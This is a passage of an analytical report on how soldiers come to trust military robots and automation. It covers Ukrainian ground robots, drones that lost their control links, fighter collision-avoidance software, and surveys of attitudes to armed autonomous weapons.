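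The totals mostly cover teleoperation. In July 2025, Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion said that a ground robot needs a crew, and that robots had so far reduced his unit's risk but not its number of personnel (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers*). On a mission that the Associated Press described in September 2025, one soldier drove the robot with a joystick while another flew a drone overhead to show him the way, because the robot had no camera.

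Driving robots remotely has become harder as routes have grown longer. Manufacturers designed many early robots for a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now run for 15 to 20 kilometres or more, and a mission can require hours of uninterrupted control. Crews switch between radio, Starlink satellite terminals, fibre-optic cable and relay drones. War on the Rocks reports that since mid-2026 Russia has used dedicated systems to jam the frequencies Starlink relies on. A robot that loses its video link can end up stranded in a crater or on an open road. Units therefore want robots that can navigate on their own, but the mission totals are little evidence of whether soldiers trust them to do so.

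### The Lava regiment's supply run

In October 2026 the Lava regiment, a National Guard unit that fights near Kharkiv and Kupiansk, reported that a robot had driven itself for 93 percent of a 20-kilometre supply route and that an operator had driven the other 1.4 kilometres. Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator* calls this the first mission of its kind in combat conditions, but the whole account comes from the regiment's own social media post.

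The regiment prepared the route beforehand. A separate robot drove along it with a laser scanner, and software turned the scan into a three-dimensional model. The supply robot then followed the model, using its cameras to recognise the road, the roadside and any obstacles. The operator could adjust the route and set the speed for individual sections.

Such a model can go out of date, like the recorded maps that Spot uses. A shell may crater the road an hour after the scan, or a burnt-out vehicle may block it. The cameras should detect such changes, but the regiment has not published figures on how often they do. Another robot must first survive the route to scan it. If each scan serves only one delivery, the method doubles the number of robots that cross dangerous ground. Scanning adds very little risk per delivery if the scan stays usable for twenty. The method's value in combat therefore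 depends heavily on how long a scan lasts under shelling, which the published accounts do not address.

LB.ua's *Військові полку Лава вперше провели успішну місію НРК під керуванням штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, said autonomy helps most on stretches where an operator struggles to steer at high speed or where the link may drop. An operator may sensibly hand over control there without trusting the software very much. If he would fail on one such stretch in five because the video freezes, software that fails on one in ten is the better choice, even though it is still unreliable.

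Kopach also said that the operator changes from a driver to a dispatcher, and that one dispatcher would eventually handle several robots. Dyer had described the same change at iRobot sixteen years earlier.

Some later reports left out the takeover. The news agency UNIAN wrote that the vehicle travelled nearly 20 kilometres "without human intervention", and UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* also stated that the operator did not intervene. The headline of Mukhina (2026), *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, describes the robot covering almost 20 kilometres "with no one steering". These reports may have rounded up the 18.6 kilometres that the robot drove by itself, but they give the impression that nobody needed to step in.

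The takeover is arguably the most useful detail for anyone deciding how closely to supervise such a robot, but the accounts do not include the reason for it or how long it lasted. The regiment's operators may have planned it because they knew the software could not handle that stretch, which would suggest well-calibrated trust. Or the robot may have run into difficulty on a stretch they had expected it to handle.

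Its length matters because the operator's share of the distance can understate his share of the work, as with the US Army vehicles that Shoemaker described. If the robot averaged 12 kilometres an hour on its own and 4 under the operator's control (both speeds are invented), the operator would have been at the controls for 18 percent of the time.

The Army vehicles had also reached 93 percent of the distance at Fort Indiantown Gap more than twenty years earlier. The matching percentages alone don't show whether anything has improved, because a supply route under drone attack is a much harsher test than an American training area.

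The regiment reported a single run. By the calculation for records with no failures, one success is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95 percent. The regiment had also helped set the technical requirements for the software, which Apex AI is developing, and had taken part in the field trials. It therefore had an interest in showing that the system worked. Knowing the number of earlier attempts would make the result easier to interpret.

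### What operators, medics and the wounded say

Operators tend to justify using robots by comparing them with sending a person. Akim, a soldier who worked from a basement near Kostiantynivka, told AP that whenever a drone or robot does something, one of his side's fighters doesn't have to. His platoon commander, Miami, was more reserved, saying a robot could not fully replace people. (Both gave only their call signs.) Their ten-man team was then just starting to use ground robots. More than a year later, UNIAN reused their remarks in its report on the Lava mission, where they read like reactions to a self-driving robot, although both men had been talking about vehicles that a soldier drives with a joystick.

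Miami said that his team had not evacuated many wounded soldiers by robot, and that some refused to go because it was dangerous. The robots moved slowly, usually over open ground, and his platoon could lose three or four of them in a week. A wounded man strapped to a robot has far more at stake than its operator in a basement. He may still trust the steering when he refuses, because a Russian drone can attack a robot that is following its route perfectly.

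Evacuation by robot is often better than the alternative. Vehicles may be unable to get closer than 10 to 20 kilometres to the most forward positions, and wounded soldiers sometimes wait days or weeks. In the Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine’s drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive*, medical commanders describe ground robots as usually the last hope of evacuation, though not a certain one. Officers watching a robot's video feed in January 2026 clapped when it delivered a wounded soldier to the medics. Many units still had no such robots. A soldier who accepts evacuation under these conditions relies on the robot but may not trust it much.

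A robot's good record can also quickly become a poor guide to how it will perform. Dmytro Styranets, chief medical officer of the Khartiia brigade, said that robots had moved smoothly through his unit's sector until Russian drones began to target them intensely. Russian forces also watched the robots' routes and destroyed roads and pontoon bridges along them. An operator who had judged the robots by their earlier trips would have expected too much of them, even though the robots and their software had not changed. By August, a single rescue used up four robots, according to the headline of Murdoch (2026), *Four ground robots for one evacuation*.

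To rescue one soldier, a crew may have to accept long missions, lost communications and destroyed robots. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot called Bizon took more than 12 hours to fetch a casualty, travelling about 12 kilometres each way. An attack drone hit it and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived. Another soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed six robots on the way to him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre mission. War on the Rocks considers the loss of the six robots justified because the alternative was to send rescue teams repeatedly through the same ground.

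A robot can also endanger the people it reaches. Dagens' *Ukrainian troops risk their lives to recover disabled battlefield robots* retells a case near Kostyantynivka in which a robot brought supplies to a wounded soldier who was sheltering with two Russian prisoners. Russian forces noticed the movement and attacked with artillery and drones, and one of the prisoners died. Infantry in hidden positions therefore have good reason to worry that a robot will reveal their location, even when it delivers its supplies successfully.

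Some soldiers go out to recover damaged robots. The 25th Airborne Brigade released footage of such a recovery near Pokrovsk and called the robots "brothers-in-arms". The phrase comes from a public statement, so it's weak evidence of what soldiers feel. The brigade also said it recovered the robots because they still had missions to complete. Whatever the motive, recovery brings back the danger that Dyer complained about at iRobot.

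### What the mission counts leave out

Ukraine's mission totals come from a system in which units log each successful mission in Delta, the military's battlefield-management software, and earn points they can spend on equipment. The October total therefore probably leaves out failed missions. The points also give units an incentive to choose trips they expect to complete and to report them promptly.

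The success rate of robot rescues depends on whether a report counts casualties or robots. The rescue that took seven robots counts as one success in one case by casualties, but one in seven, or 14 percent, by robots sent. A commander deciding whether robots are worth their price may prefer the first figure. An engineer who wants to know whether they navigate well needs the cause of each loss instead of either figure, because a robot that a drone destroys on the correct path has not made a navigation error.

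Growth in the mission totals is also poor evidence of growing trust. According to the military analyst Mick Ryan, the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 in January 2026 to 230 in May, and President Zelenskyy ordered the supply of 50,000 robots in April. Missions could have multiplied for those reasons alone, even if operators trusted the robots no more than before.

Even basic figures conflict. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally since 2022 was only 3,213. UA.News attributes the January total of 7,511 missions to the National Guard, while the Kyiv Independent gives the same number for the whole military.

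UA.News also reports that robots carry out at most 0.3 percent of all medical evacuations, while the 3rd Assault Brigade says that robots now do all of its evacuations from the battlefield. Both may be true, because the brigade is unusually well equipped and the national figure may include ambulance journeys far behind the front, where robots aren't needed. Either figure alone would be very misleading about how far the wounded depend on robots.

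The reports do not compare units that use robots with similar units that do not. Such a comparison would be difficult because the brigades with the most robots may also have better training, more drones and more money. A General Staff model from 2024 projected that systematic use could cut personnel losses in supported units by up to 30 percent. None of the reports includes soldiers' ratings of their trust in the robots or data on how often operators took over from a robot that was driving itself.

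Some of the missing information would be fairly easy to collect because Delta already tracks missions. Crews could also record whether the link failed, what the robot did next, and who took control and why. A few hundred such entries, including failures, would provide more information about autonomous navigation than another month with a record number of missions.

### Drones that did not come home

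The best-documented failures of return-to-base involve large American drones. A drone's lost-link procedure is a flight path that the crew or the software sets in advance in case the control link fails. A drone that doesn't follow this path keeps moving, unlike a parked ground robot, and can reach another country or crowded airspace within minutes.

On 13 September 2009, a US Air Force crew lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone that can carry missiles and bombs, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone should have flown a stored lost-link route until a crew could regain control, but it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace. A crewed US aircraft shot it down over a remote northern area. The Air Force's initial announcement gave no technical cause, so it is unclear from this account whether the stored route was wrong or the aircraft failed to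 follow it. In either case, the return function did not keep the drone on a safe course, and a pilot in another aircraft had to stop it.

The US Navy came close to needing the same safeguard eleven months later. On 2 August 2010, operators at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland were testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter about 24 feet long that weighed more than 3,000 pounds. The aviation magazine FlightGlobal reports that they lost contact with it about 75 minutes after takeoff. A Navy spokesman said in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* that a program should then have brought the aircraft straight back to the airfield to land.

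The Fire Scout instead flew 23 miles to the north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. It was flying at 2,000 feet and came within 40 miles of the capital, according to Security Magazine. The operators took about half an hour to regain control, then guided it home. The military had almost sent fighter aircraft after it, as the title of IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters nearly sent to intercept runaway drone that veered off course* indicates.

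The Navy blamed a software anomaly that let the aircraft depart from its programmed behaviour. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), citing an officer's statement to the magazine Aviation Week, adds that a user's action contributed. If so, testing the return software alone might never have revealed the fault. Engineers would also have had to test it after the mistakes operators make and the unusual commands they give in practice.

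The operators regained control of the aircraft by switching to another ground control station. The aircraft could evidently still receive commands, which suggests that at least part of the problem lay in the first station or its connection. A faster switch might have ended the emergency before the aircraft reached restricted airspace. In this case, a second way of reaching the aircraft was more useful for oversight than the automatic function meant to make it unnecessary.

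The Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts, opened an inquiry and restricted how they could fly. Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010) reports that flights were due to resume on 20 September, at Yuma in Arizona instead of in Maryland. The move reduced the harm another stray flight could do, because Yuma is far from Washington, but making such a flight less likely depended on the software repair.

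Two accidents are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how many times a Reaper or Fire Scout lost its link and returned normally. Those returns don't make the news, so news reports exaggerate how often drones stray, while Ukraine's mission totals tend to obscure failed trips. An operator could easily trust return-to-base too little after learning about it from the news, or could trust it too much after learning about it from official totals.

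### Return-to-home over Ukraine

The small drones that Ukrainian units fly have an equivalent function, usually called return-to-home. Pilots have reason to be wary of it because the drone may be unable to find its home point, and the enemy may use that point to locate the pilot.

Jamming can leave a drone without a working position fix. DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight*, a guide for civil pilots updated in August 2026, warns that return-to-home can then backfire. Drones made by the Chinese manufacturer DJI can hold steady with downward-facing cameras when they lose the satellite signal, but only between about half a metre and 30 metres up, in enough light and over ground with visible texture. This method fails over snow and water, so a pilot on a winter night may have no automatic fallback.

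Spoofing is more dangerous, because the drone still sets off for home but flies to the wrong place. In the undated Military Times article *US forces could learn from intense electronic war battle in Ukraine*, a Ukrainian colonel says his country had lost nearly 100 drones to spoofing. He does not say how many were trying to return.

Engineers have developed ways around both problems. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, the Estonian company KrattWorks makes a drone that compares its camera's view with stored satellite images. It can return home or continue through the jammed area until it regains a satellite fix. In the offensive near Lyman in 2026, Ukraine's 3rd Corps put radio beacons on the ground to keep its drones flying through heavy jamming, according to Ryan. Soldiers who refuse to use return-to-home on an ordinary drone therefore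 should not automatically refuse it on one that finds its position differently.

The second problem became urgent in the first weeks of the full-scale invasion. DJI sold a receiver called AeroScope that picked up identification signals from DJI drones. sUAS News' *Has DJI throttled Aeroscope in Ukraine?* (2022) reproduces advice by Taras Troiak that had circulated on Facebook. He warned that AeroScope could display a drone's position, flight history and home point, as well as the pilot's position, and that Russian forces had receivers with a range of up to 40 kilometres.

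Troiak told pilots to launch from a safe distance, fly to where they meant to work and bring the drone back to the launch site. He also told them to switch the drone on exactly where it would land. If they switched it on beside the road and walked to the site, it could store more than one point and so show the direction they had taken. They were also to turn off satellite positioning on the phone attached to the controller.

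He advised pilots to choose the home point carefully. He did not tell them to switch off return-to-home, and doing so would probably not have hidden them, because the broadcast gave away the stored point. Many pilots dealt with the broadcast itself. C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022) describes free software, released that May, that hid drones from AeroScope. DJI had claimed that nobody could turn the signal off.

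There is good evidence that Ukrainian pilots disabled one built-in function because it exposed them, and that jamming makes return-to-home unreliable. This evidence does not show how many pilots have disabled return-to-home, or whether those who did were worried about jamming or about exposing their own position. One-way attack drones complicate any count because they are not meant to return.

Drone pilots are still in danger. Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) reports that an elite Russian unit called Rubikon tracks and kills them. One Ukrainian operator said that drones, unlike pilots, were easy to replace.

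His remark shows why declining the function can be sound judgment. Suppose that return-to-home would save a drone in 40 percent of lost links and that it leads the enemy to the crew in 1 percent. Let *D* be the value of the drone and *C* the cost of losing the crew. Leaving the function on is worthwhile only if

0.40 × *D* > 0.01 × *C*,

which means that the crew must be worth less than 40 drones. No commander would accept that for a cheap quadcopter. The percentages are hypothetical, but the crew is worth so much more than the drone that even a small risk of exposure can outweigh a large chance of getting the drone back.

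Jamming makes the return-to-home function less useful by lowering the chance that the drone gets back. If that chance falls from 40 percent to 4, the function is worth using only when the crew is worth less than four drones. Pilots can often do better than simply switching the function on or off, because they can also move the home point to reduce the risk of exposure. A point in an empty field 500 metres away might cut that risk to a tenth of what it was while still letting the crew collect the drone later.

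A pilot who declines to use return-to-home over Ukraine may understand accurately how it works, though Lee and See would class his refusal of reliable automation as disuse. He might use it happily on a training ground at home. A researcher who recorded only that he had switched it off would mistake well-calibrated trust for distrust. To tell the two apart, the researcher would have to ask what the pilot expected the drone to do and what he thought would happen to him if it did.

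### Fighter pilots and automatic collision avoidance

US fighter pilots have answered similar questions about a system that takes control of their aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, entered service on the Air Force's F-16s in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, for example because he has blacked out, the software rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and then returns control to the pilot.

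The system waits until almost the last moment when it can still prevent the crash. The Idaho engineers' braking software worked similarly, but the delay has an extra purpose in the F-16. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground deliberately, so a system that stepped in early would constantly interrupt them and give them a reason to turn it off. Pilots can also override the system.

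Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, surveyed 142 Air Force pilots online. Trust was related to characteristics of the pilots, to what they had learned about the system and to the situation. The survey had more respondents than most studies of soldiers and robots, and the pilots were judging a system in operational use. But it recorded their opinions only once, so it cannot show whether experience had changed those opinions.

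*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports first-year results from interviews with F-16 pilots. Pilots generally trusted and accepted Auto-GCAS, while keeping what the researchers call a healthy scepticism. Reports of lives saved strengthened their trust. Lee and See had named reputation as a source of trust, and these reports described the system doing what it was built to do. Stories about ground robots in Ukraine often concern rescues in which a person drove the robot, so they are a much weaker guide to what a robot will do alone.

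Pilots tended to attribute the system's faults to hardware. This may have protected their trust in the software, because a broken component is weak evidence about whether the software would make the right decision. The Beta model does not account for such explanations, since it treats every failure as evidence against the machine. Pilots may have been right about the cause, but a habit of blaming hardware could lead an operator to excuse a real flaw in the software.

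Two of the findings surprised the researchers. Pilots said that an activation did not damage the system's reputation, and a cue that warned of an approaching recovery had the potential to change how they flew. Such a cue can help pilots understand what the aircraft is about to do, but it could also lead them to treat the edge of the safety margin as a normal place to fly. Return-to-base might similarly lead an operator to drive a ground robot further behind a hill because he expects it to come back if the link fails. Nobody appears to have tested this.

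*Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that novices trusted the system about as much as experienced pilots did but showed more potential for complacency. A unit that measured only trust would have missed this difference. However, a greater potential for complacency does not show that novices flew less safely.

The Auto-GCAS studies come closer than any report from Ukraine to measuring trust in automation that acts without a command in dangerous conditions. However, they rely on what pilots said and have no matched group flying without the system. The pilots' situation is also unusually favourable to trust, because the pilot is on board and almost always wants to avoid the crash that the software is designed to prevent. A robot that returns to base on its own may leave behind a wounded soldier who was about to climb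 on, or lead an enemy drone to its operator's shelter. The operator therefore has to trust that the robot can return and also judge whether it should return at that moment.

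## What soldiers say about robots that use force

The F-16 pilots were judging a system they flew with, but many of the soldiers asked about armed autonomous robots had to imagine one from a sentence or two of description. Their answers are fairly good evidence of which tasks they would hand over and on what conditions, but weaker evidence of what they would do with a real robot beside them.

### Moving, observing, carrying and firing

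In the 2010s, US Army researchers interviewed soldiers about a proposed robotic squad member, a ground robot that would accompany an infantry squad. Twelve were junior enlisted soldiers and six were senior non-commissioned officers (NCOs). The interviewers took them through a mission with events such as mortar and sniper fire, and asked which tasks they would trust the robot to do. The most common answers were:

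| Level of trust | Junior soldiers | Senior NCOs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Scouting routes, checking for bombs, knowing its own position | Carrying equipment, evacuating casualties |
| Some | Evacuating casualties | Reconnaissance, sending some reports |
| None | Firing without human intervention | Firing without human involvement, moving and thinking entirely on its own |

Both groups put firing last. But the NCOs also had no trust in a robot that moved entirely on its own, so soldiers do not accept an autonomous robot just because it is unarmed. With so few people and no consensus in either group, the differences between the columns mean little.

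Soldiers who distrusted the robot's judgement often still wanted it to carry a gun. Nine of the twelve junior soldiers favoured mounting a weapon, and seven of those nine wanted another soldier involved in any decision to fire. They feared the robot would hit their own side or shoot at targets out of range. Eleven wanted it to be able to evacuate casualties, but eight of those eleven thought a soldier should go along to return fire and protect the wounded person, not because of any concern about the robot's steering.

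An older survey had more respondents and a clearer comparison between tasks. Moshkina and Arkin, in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, report answers collected online in 2007 from 430 people, 127 of whom had military experience. Respondents rated whether it was acceptable to use a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control or an autonomous robot in six roles. The percentages of those with military experience who agreed were:

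| Role | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 92 | 92 | 85 |
| Average of all six roles | 87 | 79 | 55 |
| Crowd control | 78 | 61 | 32 |

Replacing a soldier with an autonomous robot lowered acceptance by 7 percentage points for reconnaissance and by 46 for crowd control. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that people object more to robots in roles where they may use force against non-combatants. This would also explain why even a robot under a soldier's control lost support in crowd control but not in reconnaissance.

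The survey's wording probably made the autonomous robot more acceptable. Moshkina and Arkin defined it as a robot that makes its own decisions, including whether to use lethal force, but told respondents that it would follow the same rules of engagement as a human soldier. The answers therefore show whether people would accept a robot that obeyed the rules, but not whether they trusted it to obey them.

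The sample was also unusual. Participants volunteered after seeing notices at robotics conferences, in online groups and in magazines, and about half of those with military experience had also done robotics research. Of the 87 people whose answers were too incomplete to use, 43 percent stopped when they reached the questions about roles and situations. Moshkina and Arkin suspect that the subject made them uncomfortable. If so, the published figures overstate acceptance.

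### How much control soldiers would give up

In early 2019, researchers surveyed more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Nearly all were aged 18 to 24. Galliott and Wyatt, in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report how willing they were to deploy on a combat mission in a team with "potentially lethal robots" of four kinds:

- An operator controls every function of the robot. Only 3.3 percent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling.
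- Operators control the robot, but it can perform some preprogrammed functions independently. The figure was 6 percent.
- The robot uses preprogrammed "decision making" to determine how to employ force in predefined areas, without direct human oversight. A slim majority, 51.7 percent, were still willing or somewhat willing.
- The robot imitates human-level decision-making, sets and completes its own tasks in any environment without human input, and learns from its mistakes. About 42 percent of navy respondents, 48 percent of army respondents and 50 percent of air force respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling.

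In Galliott and Wyatt's figures, weighted by the size of each service, about 47 percent of respondents were unwilling to some degree to deploy alongside the most autonomous robot. The others were uncertain or willing to some degree, and 13.2 percent said outright that they were willing. These figures do not support Galliott and Wyatt's conclusion that a "significant majority" would be unwilling.

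The descriptions also changed in several ways at once. Unlike the second robot, the third made decisions about force and worked without the respondent's direct oversight. The fourth also learned, chose its own tasks and worked anywhere. A cadet might reject the fourth robot because it could kill without permission or because its behaviour would keep changing, and we can't tell which from the answers. No description covered only robots that drive themselves but leave all firing to a person, although the second could include one.

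Some respondents may have reacted more to the word "robot" than to what the machine does. Galliott and Wyatt point out that the first two descriptions could fit equipment already in use, such as remotely operated gun turrets. They doubt that these cadets would refuse to serve in a unit that had such equipment.

Respondents also rated risks, with more than 86 percent calling targeting accuracy important, compared with 83 percent for safety, 75.5 percent for loss of human control and 59.4 percent for accountability. Among benefits, 83 to 89 percent considered it important to reduce harm to their own forces, allies and civilians, while fewer than 12 percent considered reducing harm to enemy combatants important.

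The survey's respondents were trainee officers preparing for their first command, and the researchers did not survey any commanders for comparison. Yet Government Executive's news article *Soldiers Don't Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* reported that "frontline military personnel" were more apprehensive than their commanders.

### Senior officers and randomised descriptions

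Respondents who rate each risk separately can call all of them important. In October 2023, Lieutenant Colonel Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College used a design that required trade-offs. He described it in an essay for the Modern War Institute, which Brookings' *Trust but verify* also carried.

Nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges each read nine descriptions of a new AI-enhanced military technology in a hypothetical war with a near-peer adversary. Nine attributes, such as the technology's purpose, its precision and the degree of human supervision, varied at random. After each description, the officers rated their trust in working with the technology from 1 to 5. Because the attributes varied independently, Lushenko could estimate the separate effect of each one by averaging the ratings for every description that shared it.

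Officers trusted the technology more when it had a non-lethal use, such as collecting intelligence, when people supervised it, and when it rarely misidentified targets. Their trust dropped sharply for autonomous lethal strikes. They also cared about civilian casualties, the protection of their own troops, the contribution to the mission, and compliance with international law. Weak oversight reduced their trust even when they were told that rivals such as China or Russia were adopting similar systems.

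Compared with the Australian survey, this is better evidence that lethal use and lack of supervision each matter. But the more than 800 ratings came from fewer than 100 people. The officers were also a convenience sample, and Lushenko says they do not represent the US military.

In November 2023 he repeated the experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students as officers. The cadets were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept misidentified targets, especially when the technology contributed most to the mission. Future officers may therefore accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for military advantage, even if they rate accuracy as important, as the Australians did.

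### What soldiers ask of armed robots

US Army researchers asked soldiers more practical questions between December 2023 and September 2024, partly at the events where they were collecting data on trust. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) summarises the four questionnaires they used. In one, they asked 88 people for written advice to engineers who develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. In another, they asked 140 people how far they agreed with ten statements about battlefield robots. In the other two, they asked 22 and 10 people how confident an AI system would have to be before a soldier acted on its information.

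Some respondents said they would never use a lethal autonomous weapon. Others would accept one if a person supervised it, gave permission or pulled the trigger, and some would let AI identify, target and engage. In general, respondents were more comfortable with AI for surveillance and for detecting and identifying targets. They seemed less confident in its mobility, which is consistent with the NCOs' doubts about a robot that moved entirely on its own. The summary gives no counts, so it is unclear how common each position was.

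In written answers, respondents wanted software to distinguish friend from foe at least 90 percent of the time, and some demanded 100 percent for friendly troops and civilians. Soldiers gave lower figures in the questionnaires about confidence, where they wanted the AI to report at least 60 percent confidence before they acted and required 70 to 80 percent on average.

If the software's confidence is well calibrated, a reading of 75 percent means that it is wrong one time in four. Soldiers who demand near-perfect identification could hardly accept that error rate for opening fire. They may have been thinking of earlier steps, such as pointing a camera at a possible target, where acting on a doubtful detection is reasonable. The questions covered the whole sequence from finding a target to attacking it, and the summary does not separate the steps.

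Even 90 percent accuracy may offer less protection than it seems to. Suppose 10 of 100 people in a street are enemy fighters, and the software correctly classifies 90 percent of the fighters and 90 percent of everyone else. It will flag nine fighters and nine other people, so half of those it flags will not be fighters. A useful requirement therefore has to set a limit on wrong targets for a particular setting.

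In the March 2025 briefing on the same surveys, Mezzacappa reported that soldiers most often asked for simplicity and reliability. They also wanted emergency stops, kill switches, self-destruct mechanisms and a display of the system's status. One asked developers to "make sure the thing doesn't kill me". Soldiers wanted to control the system's lethality without a burdensome procedure.

These requests can conflict. A second confirmation before each shot gives the operator more control but slows him down, and a self-destruct charge is a hazard to nearby troops. The briefing doesn't show how soldiers would choose between the requests.

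Soldiers mostly expected to use such weapons at company level or higher, where more experienced people could oversee them and assign them to platoons. They imagined robots scouting, carrying loads, clearing routes and providing covering fire, but also lethal robots going ahead to make first contact with the enemy. This is the most exposed position for a soldier, so wanting a robot there doesn't necessarily mean trusting it to choose targets.

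Australia's future officers had somewhat different priorities. In a separate paper on design, Galliott and Wyatt found that they expected ease of use to be less of a barrier than the reliability and transparency of the system's decisions and the operator's ability to monitor it. The American soldiers wrote their own answers, while the Australians responded to lists of factors, which may explain some of the difference. Carrying a heavy controller on exercises may also make simplicity seem more important than it does at an academy.

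### Troops under fire and the aircraft above them

The longest debate about soldiers' trust in armed drones is about aircraft that people fly remotely from the ground. From 2014 to early 2015, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed about 450 US personnel who direct or help to direct air strikes for ground troops. Respondents chose between crewed aircraft and armed drones in a range of scenarios. When the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high, almost 90 percent preferred crewed aircraft.

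In their 2017 article for *Foreign Affairs*, Schneider and Macdonald argued that troops wanted a pilot who shared some of the danger. A remote crew still decided when a drone fired, so this preference is weak evidence of how troops would feel about software selecting targets. But if respondents disliked having the pilot far away, they might well object to having no pilot at all.

In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use it for that mission. Their "trust" is therefore close to a stated intention to rely on the drone. They describe their results as a snapshot of perceptions and do not claim that the perceptions were correct.

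Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), a group that included experienced drone pilots, disputed the finding in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*. They objected that some respondents were observers who were not qualified to control strikes. Respondents had also recruited one another, which tends to bring in friends with similar views. In the Marine Corps, about half of the qualified controllers served on crewed aircraft themselves. The group also argued that the survey was out of date because drone crews had since earned a reputation in the campaign against Islamic State.

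They also pointed to what controllers had done. In Sirte, Libya, more than 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning close enough to put friendly troops at significant risk, and some landed within 25 metres of them. In Manbij, Syria, drones fired more than 300 Hellfire missiles and carried out about 40 percent of the coalition's air strikes. The Hellfire's small warhead suited street fighting, where a fighter jet's larger bombs could kill the troops they were meant to protect.

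These strikes are strong evidence that controllers would rely on drones in some of the situations where Schneider and Macdonald's respondents had preferred crewed aircraft. They are weaker evidence that controllers preferred drones. A controller may have used a Reaper because it was overhead or had the right missile, and still have wanted a crewed aircraft with an equally small missile. Survey respondents chose between two options and could not say which weapon they needed, and the strike figures do not show what else was available for each strike.

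### Whether experience changes the answers

Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, suggested that respondents' limited experience with drones might explain their views. Macdonald and Schneider tested this and found that neither service in Iraq or Afghanistan nor having controlled an armed drone in combat made a statistically significant difference to these views. On average, only 20 percent of the strikes that respondents had controlled involved drones. Those with an above-average share preferred drones slightly more often, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.308).

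Contact with drone crews appeared to have a larger effect. Controllers who had spoken to drone pilots more than average were roughly twice as likely to prefer drones, and also roughly twice as likely to have no preference. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 11 times in 100 (p = 0.1146), and the informal sampling makes even that figure uncertain. Contact may have built trust, or controllers who already liked drones may have talked to their crews more.

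*Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicted that troops would learn to trust drones and that better engineering could address many of their concerns. The surveys can't test that prediction because researchers questioned each person only once.

Other comparisons suggest that more experienced soldiers are more sceptical. The senior NCOs were less positive about the robotic squad member than the junior soldiers were, and four of the six NCOs had encountered robots on deployment. War-college officers were also less trusting than cadets. But in both cases the more experienced group was also older and had different responsibilities, which could explain the difference. For example, an NCO, unlike a private, may have to give up a rifleman to operate the robot, and so have more reason to doubt it.

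In the Army surveys, soldiers making decisions about weapons asked to try them first in many adverse conditions. They also valued accounts from soldiers who had done so, past success and failure rates, and tests by disinterested third parties. A US Marine officer, Major Daniel Yurkovich, proposed letting infantry go further and train their robot's software in a game before using it in the field. His experiment was inconclusive, according to Government Executive.

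### Why answers may not predict conduct

Respondents to the same question may picture very different machines, so an officer who pictured a strike drone and one who pictured a planning assistant could give the same rating for unrelated reasons. Lushenko's essay presented his results as evidence about working with AI on the battlefield, while *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) presents what appears to be the same October 2023 survey as evidence about strategic decisions. Lushenko argues that the attitudes probably apply at every level of war, but he also cites research showing that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room.

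Soldiers also may not have the choice that researchers offer them in surveys. A cadet who says he is unwilling to deploy alongside an armed robot may later be ordered to. He can still leave it switched off or assign it to a harmless task, though a platoon leader has more freedom to do this than a private. Surveys of willingness rarely cover these smaller decisions.

Combining the surveys into a trend is risky because they sampled different groups. An apparent change in attitudes between 2007 and 2023 could simply reflect differences between people interested in robotics, Australian cadets and senior American officers. The services, questions and robots also changed between surveys.

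Asking people directly may not capture some of their reactions to robots. In a 2025 study, researchers gave 113 American undergraduates an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how readily people link an image with positive or negative words. The images showed two remotely piloted reconnaissance robots, a tracked vehicle and Spot. Students responded in 877 milliseconds on average when Spot shared a key with positive words and the tracked vehicle with negative ones, and in 939 milliseconds when the pairing was reversed. This suggests an implicit preference for Spot, perhaps because it resembles a dog.

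The preference did not correlate significantly with the students' answers to two questionnaires about robots (r = 0.05 and r = −0.09). This is not surprising, because the questionnaires covered attitudes to robots in general, and someone who dislikes all robots could still prefer the one that looks like a dog. The students were not soldiers, and the researchers did not observe anyone using either robot, so the experiment does not show whether implicit preferences predict reliance better than stated ones.

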